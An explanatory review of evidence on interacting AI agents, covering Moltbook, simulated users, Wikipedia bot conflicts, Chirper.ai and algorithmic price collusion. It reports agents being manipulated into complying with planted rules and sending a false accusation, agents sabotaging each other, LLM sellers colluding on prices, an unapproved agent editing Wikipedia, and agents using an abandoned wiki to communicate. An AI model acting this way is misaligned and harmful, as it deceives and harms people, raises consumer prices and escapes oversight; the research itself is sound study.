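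The most striking example of agents keeping each other busy was much shorter than first reported. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that two agents told to reply to each other had continued for at least nine days. The later version reports that they stopped by themselves after about an hour.

This is still weak evidence that agents cause little trouble on their own. The six agents rarely took initiative, even when their owners told them to, and scheduled tasks often failed until a software update on 10 February. The study also had no comparison group of agents running without people.

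### Which way the error goes

Leaving out the people who set agents' goals probably makes most simulations look safer than real deployments, because researchers tend to write clear, compatible tasks, while real instructions are often vague. When an owner in *Agents of Chaos* told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, the agent kept answering the same messages, and refining the instruction took several days. Simulations look less safe than real deployments when researchers build in a conflict, as Anthropic did with its three agents on one server.

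People also notice and stop errors, so a simulation containing only agents can overstate the danger. One researcher used guilt to pressure an AI agent named Ash into deleting names from its memory and promising to leave a Discord server. Ash kept agreeing to leave for more than an hour, but stayed after its owner told Ash that the server was its own.

Leaving people out of a simulation matters more when they closely supervise the real agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent interrupted about 5 per cent of work steps and experienced users about 9 per cent. On Anthropic's public programming interface, 87 per cent of tool calls for simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67 per cent for complex ones. An unsupervised simulation is therefore probably closer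 to reality for complex tasks than for simple ones. These figures don't show how many errors people caught, and people sometimes step in wrongly. Flux's owner once shut it down to end what looked like an endless loop, but a user had been prompting the messages.

Without people to supply new material, a simulation will probably exaggerate how alike agents become. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months of Moltbook. They measured how much each agent's output varied in meaning within a week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents observed for at least eight weeks averaged 0.49, while comparable Reddit users averaged 0.79. Over an agent's first four weeks, its score fell by about 0.013 a week. Agents also became slightly more like each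 other, which the earlier study, with only 12 days of data, had not found.

Some owners seem to counteract this narrowing. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners and found that those whose agents produced more varied output changed their agents' set-up about as often as the others. But 39.4 per cent of them had most recently changed the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 5.9 per cent of the others. The survey cannot show that these changes caused the variety. An experiment by Shiiku and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. AI-only groups lost diversity over repeated rounds, while groups that included people kept it.

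A simulation without people also looks safer because nobody in it can be harmed. The agent Ash published a post naming six researchers without their consent. Later, a researcher posing as Ash's owner persuaded the agent to email an invented accusation to all its contacts, and recipients were asking about it within minutes. In an agent-only run, the post and the email might look like ordinary messages.

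Leaving out attackers also makes a simulation look safer. *When Agents Talk* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, classified 228,684 Moltbook posts and found that 1.48 per cent were malicious, such as posts that tried to steal passwords or get agents to run harmful commands. Its broader estimate that 18.28 per cent of posts were harmful is less reliable, because most of those posts fall into a "manipulative" category that 10a Labs says may be too inclusive.

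Scripted attacks can only partly replace human attackers, because humans adapt. Ash refused to follow the editable rules about half the time, but the researcher who planted them reworded them after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. A test that tried each instruction only once would have measured a success rate of about half.

### Who was behind the posts on Moltbook?

Field records can mislead too, especially when it is unclear how people were involved. In Moltbook's first days, posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and hostility to humanity attracted worldwide attention and were taken as behaviour that had emerged among agents. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of it.

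Li's method relies on the timing of posts. OpenClaw at the time woke agents at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, but a person can prompt it at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is zero if all the gaps are equal. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

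Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, while 29.9 per cent were unclear. The other 82 per cent of accounts had too few posts to classify.

Li then traced six publicised topics to the first account that posted about each. A security breach had shut the platform for about 44 hours, and afterwards owners had to log their agents in again. Li reasoned that a topic that faded after the restart had probably depended on people.

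| Subject | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the subject's share after the restart | Li's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | People |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Hostility to humanity | Unclear | 7.2-fold | People |
| Stories about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | The platform's own suggestions |
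| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No subject began with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify only four of the first accounts. This is weak evidence, because so few classifiable accounts are autonomous that four picked at random would have a 51 per cent chance of including none. The falls after the restart are also ambiguous. Stories about "my human" declined more than three of the four subjects that Li attributes to people did, even though Li traces the stories to suggestions in Moltbook's instruction file.

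The timing method can mistake an autonomous agent for a human-influenced one. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time has a coefficient of about 0.7, which counts as unclear. One that posts exactly every four hours, apart from a single 44-hour gap, has a coefficient of about 1.1 over 60 intervals. The shutdown alone could make it look human-influenced, unless the calculation leaves out that gap. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person can script posts to appear at regular times.

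Li had no accounts known to be human-operated or autonomous, so the restart is the main check on the method. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours, which Li takes as a sign that human-operated accounts returned first. But Li explains a high share of autonomous accounts over the next few days by saying that they resumed before people did. These explanations conflict, though both percentages may be correct.

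Other evidence of human involvement does not depend on timing. The breach revealed that about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. It also showed that outsiders could post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's initial sample, almost all on one day and often seconds apart, so a single operator probably controlled them. Researchers who treat every account as an independent agent could mistake one person's script for a burst of social activity.

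So the famous posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, although Li has not shown that people wrote them. Even when an agent posts on its own schedule, its owner has chosen its personality and instructions.

### Simulated users make agents look better

Researchers often have a language model play the missing person. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted that few studies had directly compared the behaviour of simulated and real users. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service requests such as changing a flight or returning an order.

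Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the most favourable simulator. Most general-purpose models made the agent look more successful than it was with people. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation made it look less successful, probably because they were bad at following the task.

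Simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave more information at the start than people did, stayed polite and seldom complained. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a similarity score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Telling one model how real customers behave made it more realistic in some ways but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

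The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database. Of the conversations that failed this check, human customers considered 70.6 per cent successful. The gap of up to 14 percentage points is therefore a difference in what the agent did to the database, and the gap in customer satisfaction could be larger or smaller.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many times out of five the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 30.8 per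 cent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with people.

These errors partly cancel out when averaged over the six levels. The agent succeeded 50 per cent of the time with simulated users and 45.2 per cent with Americans, so comparing only the overall rates would miss most of the disagreement. Chance may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, which the researchers chose because the agent had failed them five times in a row. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time still has a 17 per cent chance of doing that.

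The gap also depends on who the real users are. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded less often. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. A simulation that used one model for every customer would miss these differences.

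Both studies paired one user with one agent, so they do not show how such errors add up in a population. A moderate error about one conversation can become a large error about a longer process. If a job requires three successful conversations in a row and their outcomes are independent, success rates of 77.8 and 63.6 per cent for one conversation become 47 and 26 per cent for the whole job.

### Predicting people and replacing them

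The strongest evidence in favour of simulated people comes from experiments on human behaviour. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper that opposes using simulations in place of people, concedes that GPT-4 has predicted treatment effects well. A treatment effect is the average difference an experimental change makes, such as how far a message shifts people's opinions. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects across hundreds of comparisons. Some of these came from after the model's training data ended, so it cannot simply have remembered all the results.

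The paper argues that a correct prediction doesn't show why the simulation got it right. If simulated voters become more extreme after a discussion, the model may be repeating a pattern from its training data, following the personality in its prompt or responding to what the other voters wrote. Only the last would be evidence about the effect of discussion. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) adds that the order in which agents act, or the rules for which posts they see, can determine an outcome that researchers attribute to social behaviour.

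This objection matters less when researchers only want a forecast, but even then a strong correlation between simulated and real effects doesn't guarantee an accurate one. If every simulated effect were twice as large as the real one, the correlation would still be perfect. An average response to one change is probably also easier to predict than a customer's behaviour over a whole conversation. A simulation could correctly predict which of two warnings makes users more careful and still be badly wrong about how often they stop an agent's mistakes.

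Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulated users and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers could use the results with people to correct the simulated results. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78 per cent of 10,000 tasks with simulated users, and people repeat 200 of those tasks. If the agent's success rate on the 200 tasks is 14 points lower with people than with simulated users, the corrected estimate is 64 per cent, with a margin of error of about 9 points if the two outcomes on each task are independent. The correction applies only to the kinds of people and tasks in the smaller set, so 200 conversations with cooperative customers would not correct for missing attackers.

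## Long-running bots on Wikipedia and social media

Field records can cover much longer periods than laboratory experiments, with people present throughout. One of the most detailed records comes from Wikipedia, where automated editing programs, or bots, have worked alongside volunteers since 2002. Two research groups studied how often these bots undid each other's edits and disagreed about whether the bots were in conflict.

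### What the bots do and who supervises them

Wikipedia bots make repetitive edits through their own accounts, such as removing vandalism, checking spelling, greeting new editors and maintaining links between articles. Most follow fixed rules that their operators wrote, unlike agents that run on language models. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) reports that bots usually made up less than 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia's users but made about 15 per cent of all edits in 2014.

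English Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval for each task their bot performs. The operator must state precisely what the bot will do and show that other editors support the task. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, then usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the edits and fixes any mistakes. An approved bot normally makes no more than twenty edits a minute.

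After a Wikipedia bot is approved, its operator remains responsible for any damage it causes. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. No comparable group approves all deployed AI agents.

### Ten years of reverts

A revert restores an earlier version of a page, which undoes other editors' later changes. Researchers can detect reverts without reading any text. A program computes a short code from each version of a page, and two versions with the same code are almost certainly identical. Tsvetkova and colleagues applied this method to 13 Wikipedia language editions from roughly 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots.

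Over that decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. The average was 24 for bots on German Wikipedia and 185 for those on Portuguese Wikipedia. These totals are a poor measure of conflict because bots edit far more than people do. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and the gap between the German and Portuguese bots disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each group edited.

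Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, whereas those between two people tended to come after two minutes, a day or a year. Yasseri, a co-author of the study, says in *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017) that human conflicts heat up quickly and then fade, but that bots can keep undoing each other's work steadily for years. The study suggests that bots are slower because they work through articles systematically and because the policy made them wait between edits. The required wait was only about ten seconds, so only the first reason could explain a gap of a month.

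Two bots also tended to revert each other a similar number of times, whereas among people one editor often did all the reverting. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that even bots designed to collaborate can end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their operators had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed that this conflict ended in 2013, when a central database called Wikidata began to take over those links.

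### One log, two readings

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) argue that most of these reverts were not disagreements. Both had volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. They knew the bots' work well, but they had closer ties to Wikipedia than an outside reviewer would.

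One of their examples is Xqbot and DarknessBot, which members of the first team had mentioned in interviews as a case of conflict. Both bots repair redirects, which are pages that send readers from an alternative title to the article. If an editor renames the article, an old redirect may lead only to another redirect, and a bot then points it straight to the article. The table shows what happened to the redirect page "Japan-United States relations", spelled with a hyphen.

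| Date | What people did | What the bots did | Where the redirect led afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Renamed the article, replacing the hyphen with a dash | Nothing | Title with an unspaced dash |
| February 2009 | Added spaces around the dash | Xqbot updated the redirect | Title with a spaced dash |
| September 2009 | Removed the spaces | DarknessBot updated the redirect | Title with an unspaced dash |

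DarknessBot's edit restored the exact text that Xqbot had replaced, so a program that searches for reverts will count it as one bot undoing another's work. But both bots were doing the same job with the same published code, and either could have made both edits. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article. In September, one person removed two spaces from the title. Because many other titles redirected to the same article, that change also caused 24 more reverts within a few minutes, for a total of 25.

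A real conflict can look much the same in the log. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the title. FrescoBot, which corrected link formatting, shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update lengthened them again. The two bots made 41 such reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone raised the problem and a developer fixed it. Both forms of the link look the same on the page, so readers would not have noticed the changes.

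The two cases differ in what caused each edit. Xqbot and DarknessBot made their edits only after a person had renamed the article, whereas Mathbot and FrescoBot would have kept editing indefinitely even if no person had changed anything.

A 12-hour recording of Wikipedia would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of including one of FrescoBot's runs, and recognising the loop would take at least two. But running both bots on the same list, one after the other, would have revealed the conflict almost immediately, with no need to wait two years. It was hard to know which bots to test together, because 1,549 bots form about 1.2 million pairs.

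### How much was real conflict?

To estimate how common real conflict was, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven of Wikipedia's language editions, from 2001 to 2016. They sorted the reverts by matching edit summaries against more than 60 text patterns, and checked random samples by hand. They found that 95.8 per cent of the reverts were upkeep of redirects and of links between language editions.

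They estimate that at most 4 per cent of the reverts were real conflict. This limit counts every revert that they could not classify, that they had identified as conflict, or that was labelled as a revert in its summary. Their best estimate is about 0.5 per cent, or 3,007 reverts. It includes only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit, where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on the same page.

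The two studies differ partly because they counted exchanges differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, so if Xqbot updates DarknessBot's redirect on one page and DarknessBot updates Xqbot's on another, the two appear to be retaliating against each other. Geiger and Halfaker counted each page separately and found that in about 94 per cent of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that page.

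Geiger and Halfaker make the more convincing case about what the reverts meant, but 0.5 per cent could be too low. The filter misses conflicts in which one bot wrongly undoes another's work on many pages, but only once on each. Edit summaries can also be wrong. In July 2016, a faulty bot called CyberBot II deleted parts of references while labelling the edits as rescues in its summaries. AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage, and the two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages. The researchers caught this case, but they may have classified similar faults as routine. They also knew English Wikipedia best, which may partly explain why they identified 1.39 per cent of its bot reverts as conflict, compared with at most 0.03 per cent in any other edition.

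The longer period may also have lowered the share of reverts that came from conflict. In March 2013, the bot Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Its operator had permission to remove links that Wikidata had made unnecessary, so these reverts were planned maintenance. Such large clean-ups add many harmless reverts, so conflict could have made up a larger share of reverts in the first decade.

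Even with this uncertainty, the record allows an estimate of how often conflict occurs in normal use, which experiments with a built-in conflict cannot provide. Between 0.5 and 1 per cent of bots' edits to articles reverted other bots. If 0.5 per cent of those reverts were real conflict, it affected roughly one bot edit in 20,000 to 40,000. At the upper limit of 4 per cent, it affected one in 2,500 to 5,000.

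These rates apply to bots under supervision. The approval process probably prevented some conflicts, and Wikipedia's editors ended others. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem. Without approval and correction, the same bots could have clashed much more often. Some conflicts came from people's instructions. For example, RussBot and Cydebot moved articles back and forth between two categories because an administrator had updated the instructions for one bot and forgotten those for the other.

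### A year of language-model accounts

Long-term interactions between older social media bots are harder to study than those between Wikipedia bots, whose accounts are labelled. Many Twitter bots posed as people, so researchers had to identify them first. Much of the research on those bots concerns propaganda and other effects on people, so it provides little evidence about how bots affect each other.

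Every account on Chirper.ai is a language-model agent, so researchers don't have to work out which accounts are bots. The site opened in April 2023, and *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reported more than 45,000 accounts a few months later. A person creates an agent by writing a short description of its identity, called a backstory. The platform then runs the agent, which has a memory of its past activity and can post, reply and follow other accounts.

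*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts written by 32,000 agents over about a year. The longer agents had been on the site, the less their posts resembled their backstories. The average similarity between posts by agents connected by a follow rose about sixfold over a year. This rise also appeared among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so it did not depend on the backstories.

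These changes are consistent with agents influencing each other, but they could have other causes. An agent that reads its own old posts might drift from its backstory even if it were alone. Connected agents could grow more alike because every agent on the platform did, for instance after a change of base model. Ruling this out would require comparing them with unconnected agents over the same months.

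Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, took more account of such changes. Their data covered about 70,000 agents on the same site, of which they analysed roughly 20,000 that wrote in English. A language model scored each agent's posts every week from 0 to 100, with lower scores for language conventionally seen as masculine and higher scores for language seen as feminine. The researchers then modelled the weekly change in an agent's score as

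Δ*X* = *φX* + *γF* + *α* + *τ* + *ε*

where *X* is the agent's score in the previous week and *F* is the average score of the accounts it followed that week. The term *α* covers lasting differences between agents, *τ* covers anything that affected all agents in the same week, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The number *φ* measures how strongly an agent returns to its usual style. If *γ* is positive, agents move towards the accounts they follow.

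Fadaei and colleagues found evidence of this influence, and also that agents preferred to follow accounts that already wrote like them. Because *τ* removes platform-wide changes, this evidence is stronger than the rise in similarity alone. It is not conclusive, because the platform ran several base models and a change to one of them could have affected some groups of connected agents more than others. The study also covers only one aspect of how agents write. Both studies cover the same site and nearly the same year, so they do not independently confirm each other.

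Over the year, a growing share of follows also became mutual, and the largest hubs became less extreme than the early pattern suggested. A map made in a platform's first weeks, as in most of the Moltbook studies, may therefore be a poor guide to the network a year later.

### Language-model agents reach the wikis

Language-model agents have also begun to edit wikis, sometimes without permission. In March 2026, an agent running on Claude created several Wikipedia articles under the name TomWikiAssist. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the agent then disclosed what it was. Editors blocked it as an unapproved bot. Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, reports that the agent had been told to edit Wikipedia but had chosen the articles itself. Such an agent does not fit the bot approval process well, because its operator cannot state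 precisely what it will do.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. tbreak (2026) reports that they made their first successful edit on 24 May and began addressing each other in June, as activity rose sharply. Someone who looked only at the first few days would probably have seen separate edits and no exchange between agents.

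On the Wikimedia Foundation's sites, agents that were probably OpenAI's left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the notes did not appear to lead to coordination (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Closer supervision may have helped prevent coordination, but there may also have been too few agents using the tool at the same time.

### From fixed rules to language models

A laboratory simulation with fixed rules would not have reproduced most of the reverts on Wikipedia. The redirect bots reverted each other because people renamed articles, and Addbot made its edits because Wikidata had changed how the whole site stored links. The real conflicts often arose because separate developers wrote programs that were reasonable on their own but incompatible. Researchers could add rule changes and independently designed agents to a simulation, but they would have to guess which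 changes and combinations matter.

The Wikipedia record is a much weaker guide to how language-model agents behave once they clash. Mathbot made the same edit for more than two years because nothing in its program responded to FrescoBot. The three agents sharing a server in Anthropic's experiment responded to interference within hours, first with sabotage and often later with a truce. Language-model agents might therefore end a harmless loop sooner than Wikipedia's bots did, or turn it into a more damaging conflict.

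A bot with fixed rules also doesn't develop new habits from its contacts, so its behaviour changes only when someone changes its program or instructions. Chirper.ai provides some evidence about gradual change in language-model agents, but its agents mostly wrote posts and had no money or customers to compete for. Yasseri points out that Wikipedia's bots did not compete either, since they all aimed to improve the encyclopedia. Neither record can show how rival agents would behave after a year in the same market.

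The dispute over reverts also matters for monitoring deployed agents. Two agents that keep overwriting the same file may be in conflict, or they may be correctly following new instructions from their principals. Counting overwrites can't distinguish these cases, so monitors would also need to record what prompted each change.

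## Pricing algorithms in simulations and in markets

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, competing sellers have opposing interests, and some have used pricing software in the same markets for years. In simulations, small groups of pricing programs often settle on high prices although nobody tells them to cooperate. Pricing is therefore one of the few areas where researchers can compare a system-level failure found in simulations with long records from real markets.

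### What keeps a price high

Suppose that two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, 100 customers buy from one of the sellers or buy nothing. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who choose the first seller is

e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

If each seller charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both end up at about 1.47. This is the competitive price, and any price above it is supracompetitive. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92, the monopoly price.

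| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both charge 1.92, seller A can earn 7 more by undercutting. If B never reacted, A would keep the lower price. But if B responds and both charge the competitive price for even one round, A loses more in that round than it gained from the cut. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each seller expects the other to punish a price cut and cares enough about later profits. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to prosecute because competition authorities usually act only against explicit agreements.

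### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, placed two Q-learning programs in this market. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round and the action was one of 15 prices, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs started with no knowledge of demand and could not communicate. Each round had four steps:

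1. The program looks up the values of all 15 prices, given the last pair of prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest value or, with some probability, a random price.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's price.
4. It updates the value of the price it picked.

The update rule is

new value = (1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × (profit + *d* × best value in the next situation)

where *a* sets how fast new experience replaces old, and *d* is the weight of a profit that comes one round later. In the main experiments, *d* was 0.95. The random choices let a program discover prices that it would otherwise never try, and they become rarer over time. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, a program still chose at random about 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2 per cent of the time after a million.

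To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist would. A seller that earns 32 per round in the example has an index of about 0.85. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and random exploration, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

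The programs learned very slowly. The researchers waited until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took between about 400,000 and several million rounds. In the middle of the range, the average was 850,000. That many rounds would take about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes, and more than 2,000 years if they changed them daily.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To test this, the researchers let the programs finish learning and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. This punishment made the forced cut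 unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to the old level.

Two other checks support this interpretation. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs short-sighted by lowering *d* to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse price list could account for most of what remained. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also set nearly competitive prices. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

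### Sellers that run on language models

Language models need no such training. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, two GPT-4 agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds in the same market. Each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a program.

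Small changes in wording had a large effect. One prompt repeated the aim of protecting profit, and pairs of agents with this prompt earned close to the monopoly profit. The other included the words "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Agents with that prompt charged less, about 1.69 on average, but still well above 1.47. When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt about lower prices, they gave the same answer, so they did not lack this information.

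The agents' notes sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted earlier runs from a saved point, replaced an agent's plan with such a warning and let the agent set a new price. The warning raised prices by 0.039 on average, while a plan to undercut the rival lowered them by 0.038. Each effect is about 4 per cent of the monopoly mark-up, so the notes explain only part of the difference from competitive pricing.

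The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than it is for Q-learning. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by only about 0.01 on average in the next round, and with the second prompt by even less. Agents might have responded more strongly to a cut forced by the experimenters, but these averages suggest that prices stayed high more because agents avoided cuts than because they retaliated. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken tacit collusion, also made almost no difference.

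The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the profit-gain index was about 0.43.

Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs. When agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by round three. When the researchers removed all direct communication, agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is more ambiguous, because sellers with identical costs can also charge identical prices under fierce competition, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were. Agents also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated vending market.

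### Is it collusion or poor learning?

The Q-learning result has met two main objections, one about time and one about exploration. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) raised the first. According to the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With *d* at 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away counts for 0.6 per cent of a profit today, and one 850,000 rounds away counts for practically nothing, so a firm with those preferences would not wait for the learning to finish. Shorter rounds would justify a *d* closer to 1, but Q-learning works poorly when *d* is very close to 1.

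Den Boer and colleagues also object that the sellers must use the same algorithm, settings and price lists, and start at the same moment. The first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more than Q-learning, so each firm would have a reason to switch. They argue that this much synchronisation would probably require an explicit agreement, which is already illegal.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their programs earned more than competitive profits long before they finished learning, and firms could train a program in a simulation before using it. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, although their profits stayed somewhat lower. So training in advance can shorten the process, but programs trained separately still have to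 learn to collude with each other.

The second objection is that high prices may result from imperfect exploration rather than collusion. Two programs may happen to be charging a high price when their random choices have almost stopped, so neither tries a price cut that would raise its profit. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin simulated programs that trade stored electricity and found that imperfect exploration could produce this seemingly collusive behaviour. They also showed that a regulator could restore good outcomes by intervening while the programs were learning. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones. If so, better software could make such high prices less common.

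The forced price cut is a good answer for the 2020 experiment, because a cut that nobody punished would have been profitable, but it is not an answer for every other experiment. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, and they attribute the difference to how much and in what way the programs explore. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market where random falls in demand could look like a rival's price cut. Given enough time, the programs still colluded, and price wars followed both real cuts and weak demand.

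Fish and colleagues' experiment shows that the objection about learning time does not apply to language models, though it still applies to slow Q-learning. The experiment does not establish whether language models are colluding in the economists' sense or setting prices that happen to be high.

### When the sellers differ

Competing firms may choose different software, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 as sellers and changed one feature of the sellers at a time. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short period.

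| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One language-model agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language-model agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
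| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims, information or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues likewise found that two agents with different prompts kept prices high, and that the agent with the lower price earned more.

Mixing models from different developers does not reliably prevent collusion either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four AI sellers, which all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee tested every such combination of four models in 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit-gain index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, but only because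 their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Only the market with four different models scored significantly lower than the average uniform market.

Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models. Still, the results show that simulating only one model can mislead. A laboratory would have found no successful collusion if it had tested only GPT agents, but a great deal if it had tested only Claude agents. Two GPT agents among the four sellers were also enough to keep any market from settling on a stable price.

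Punishment seems to matter little in these markets too. Gemini agents opened with the highest prices and the others charged a few cents less, so Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

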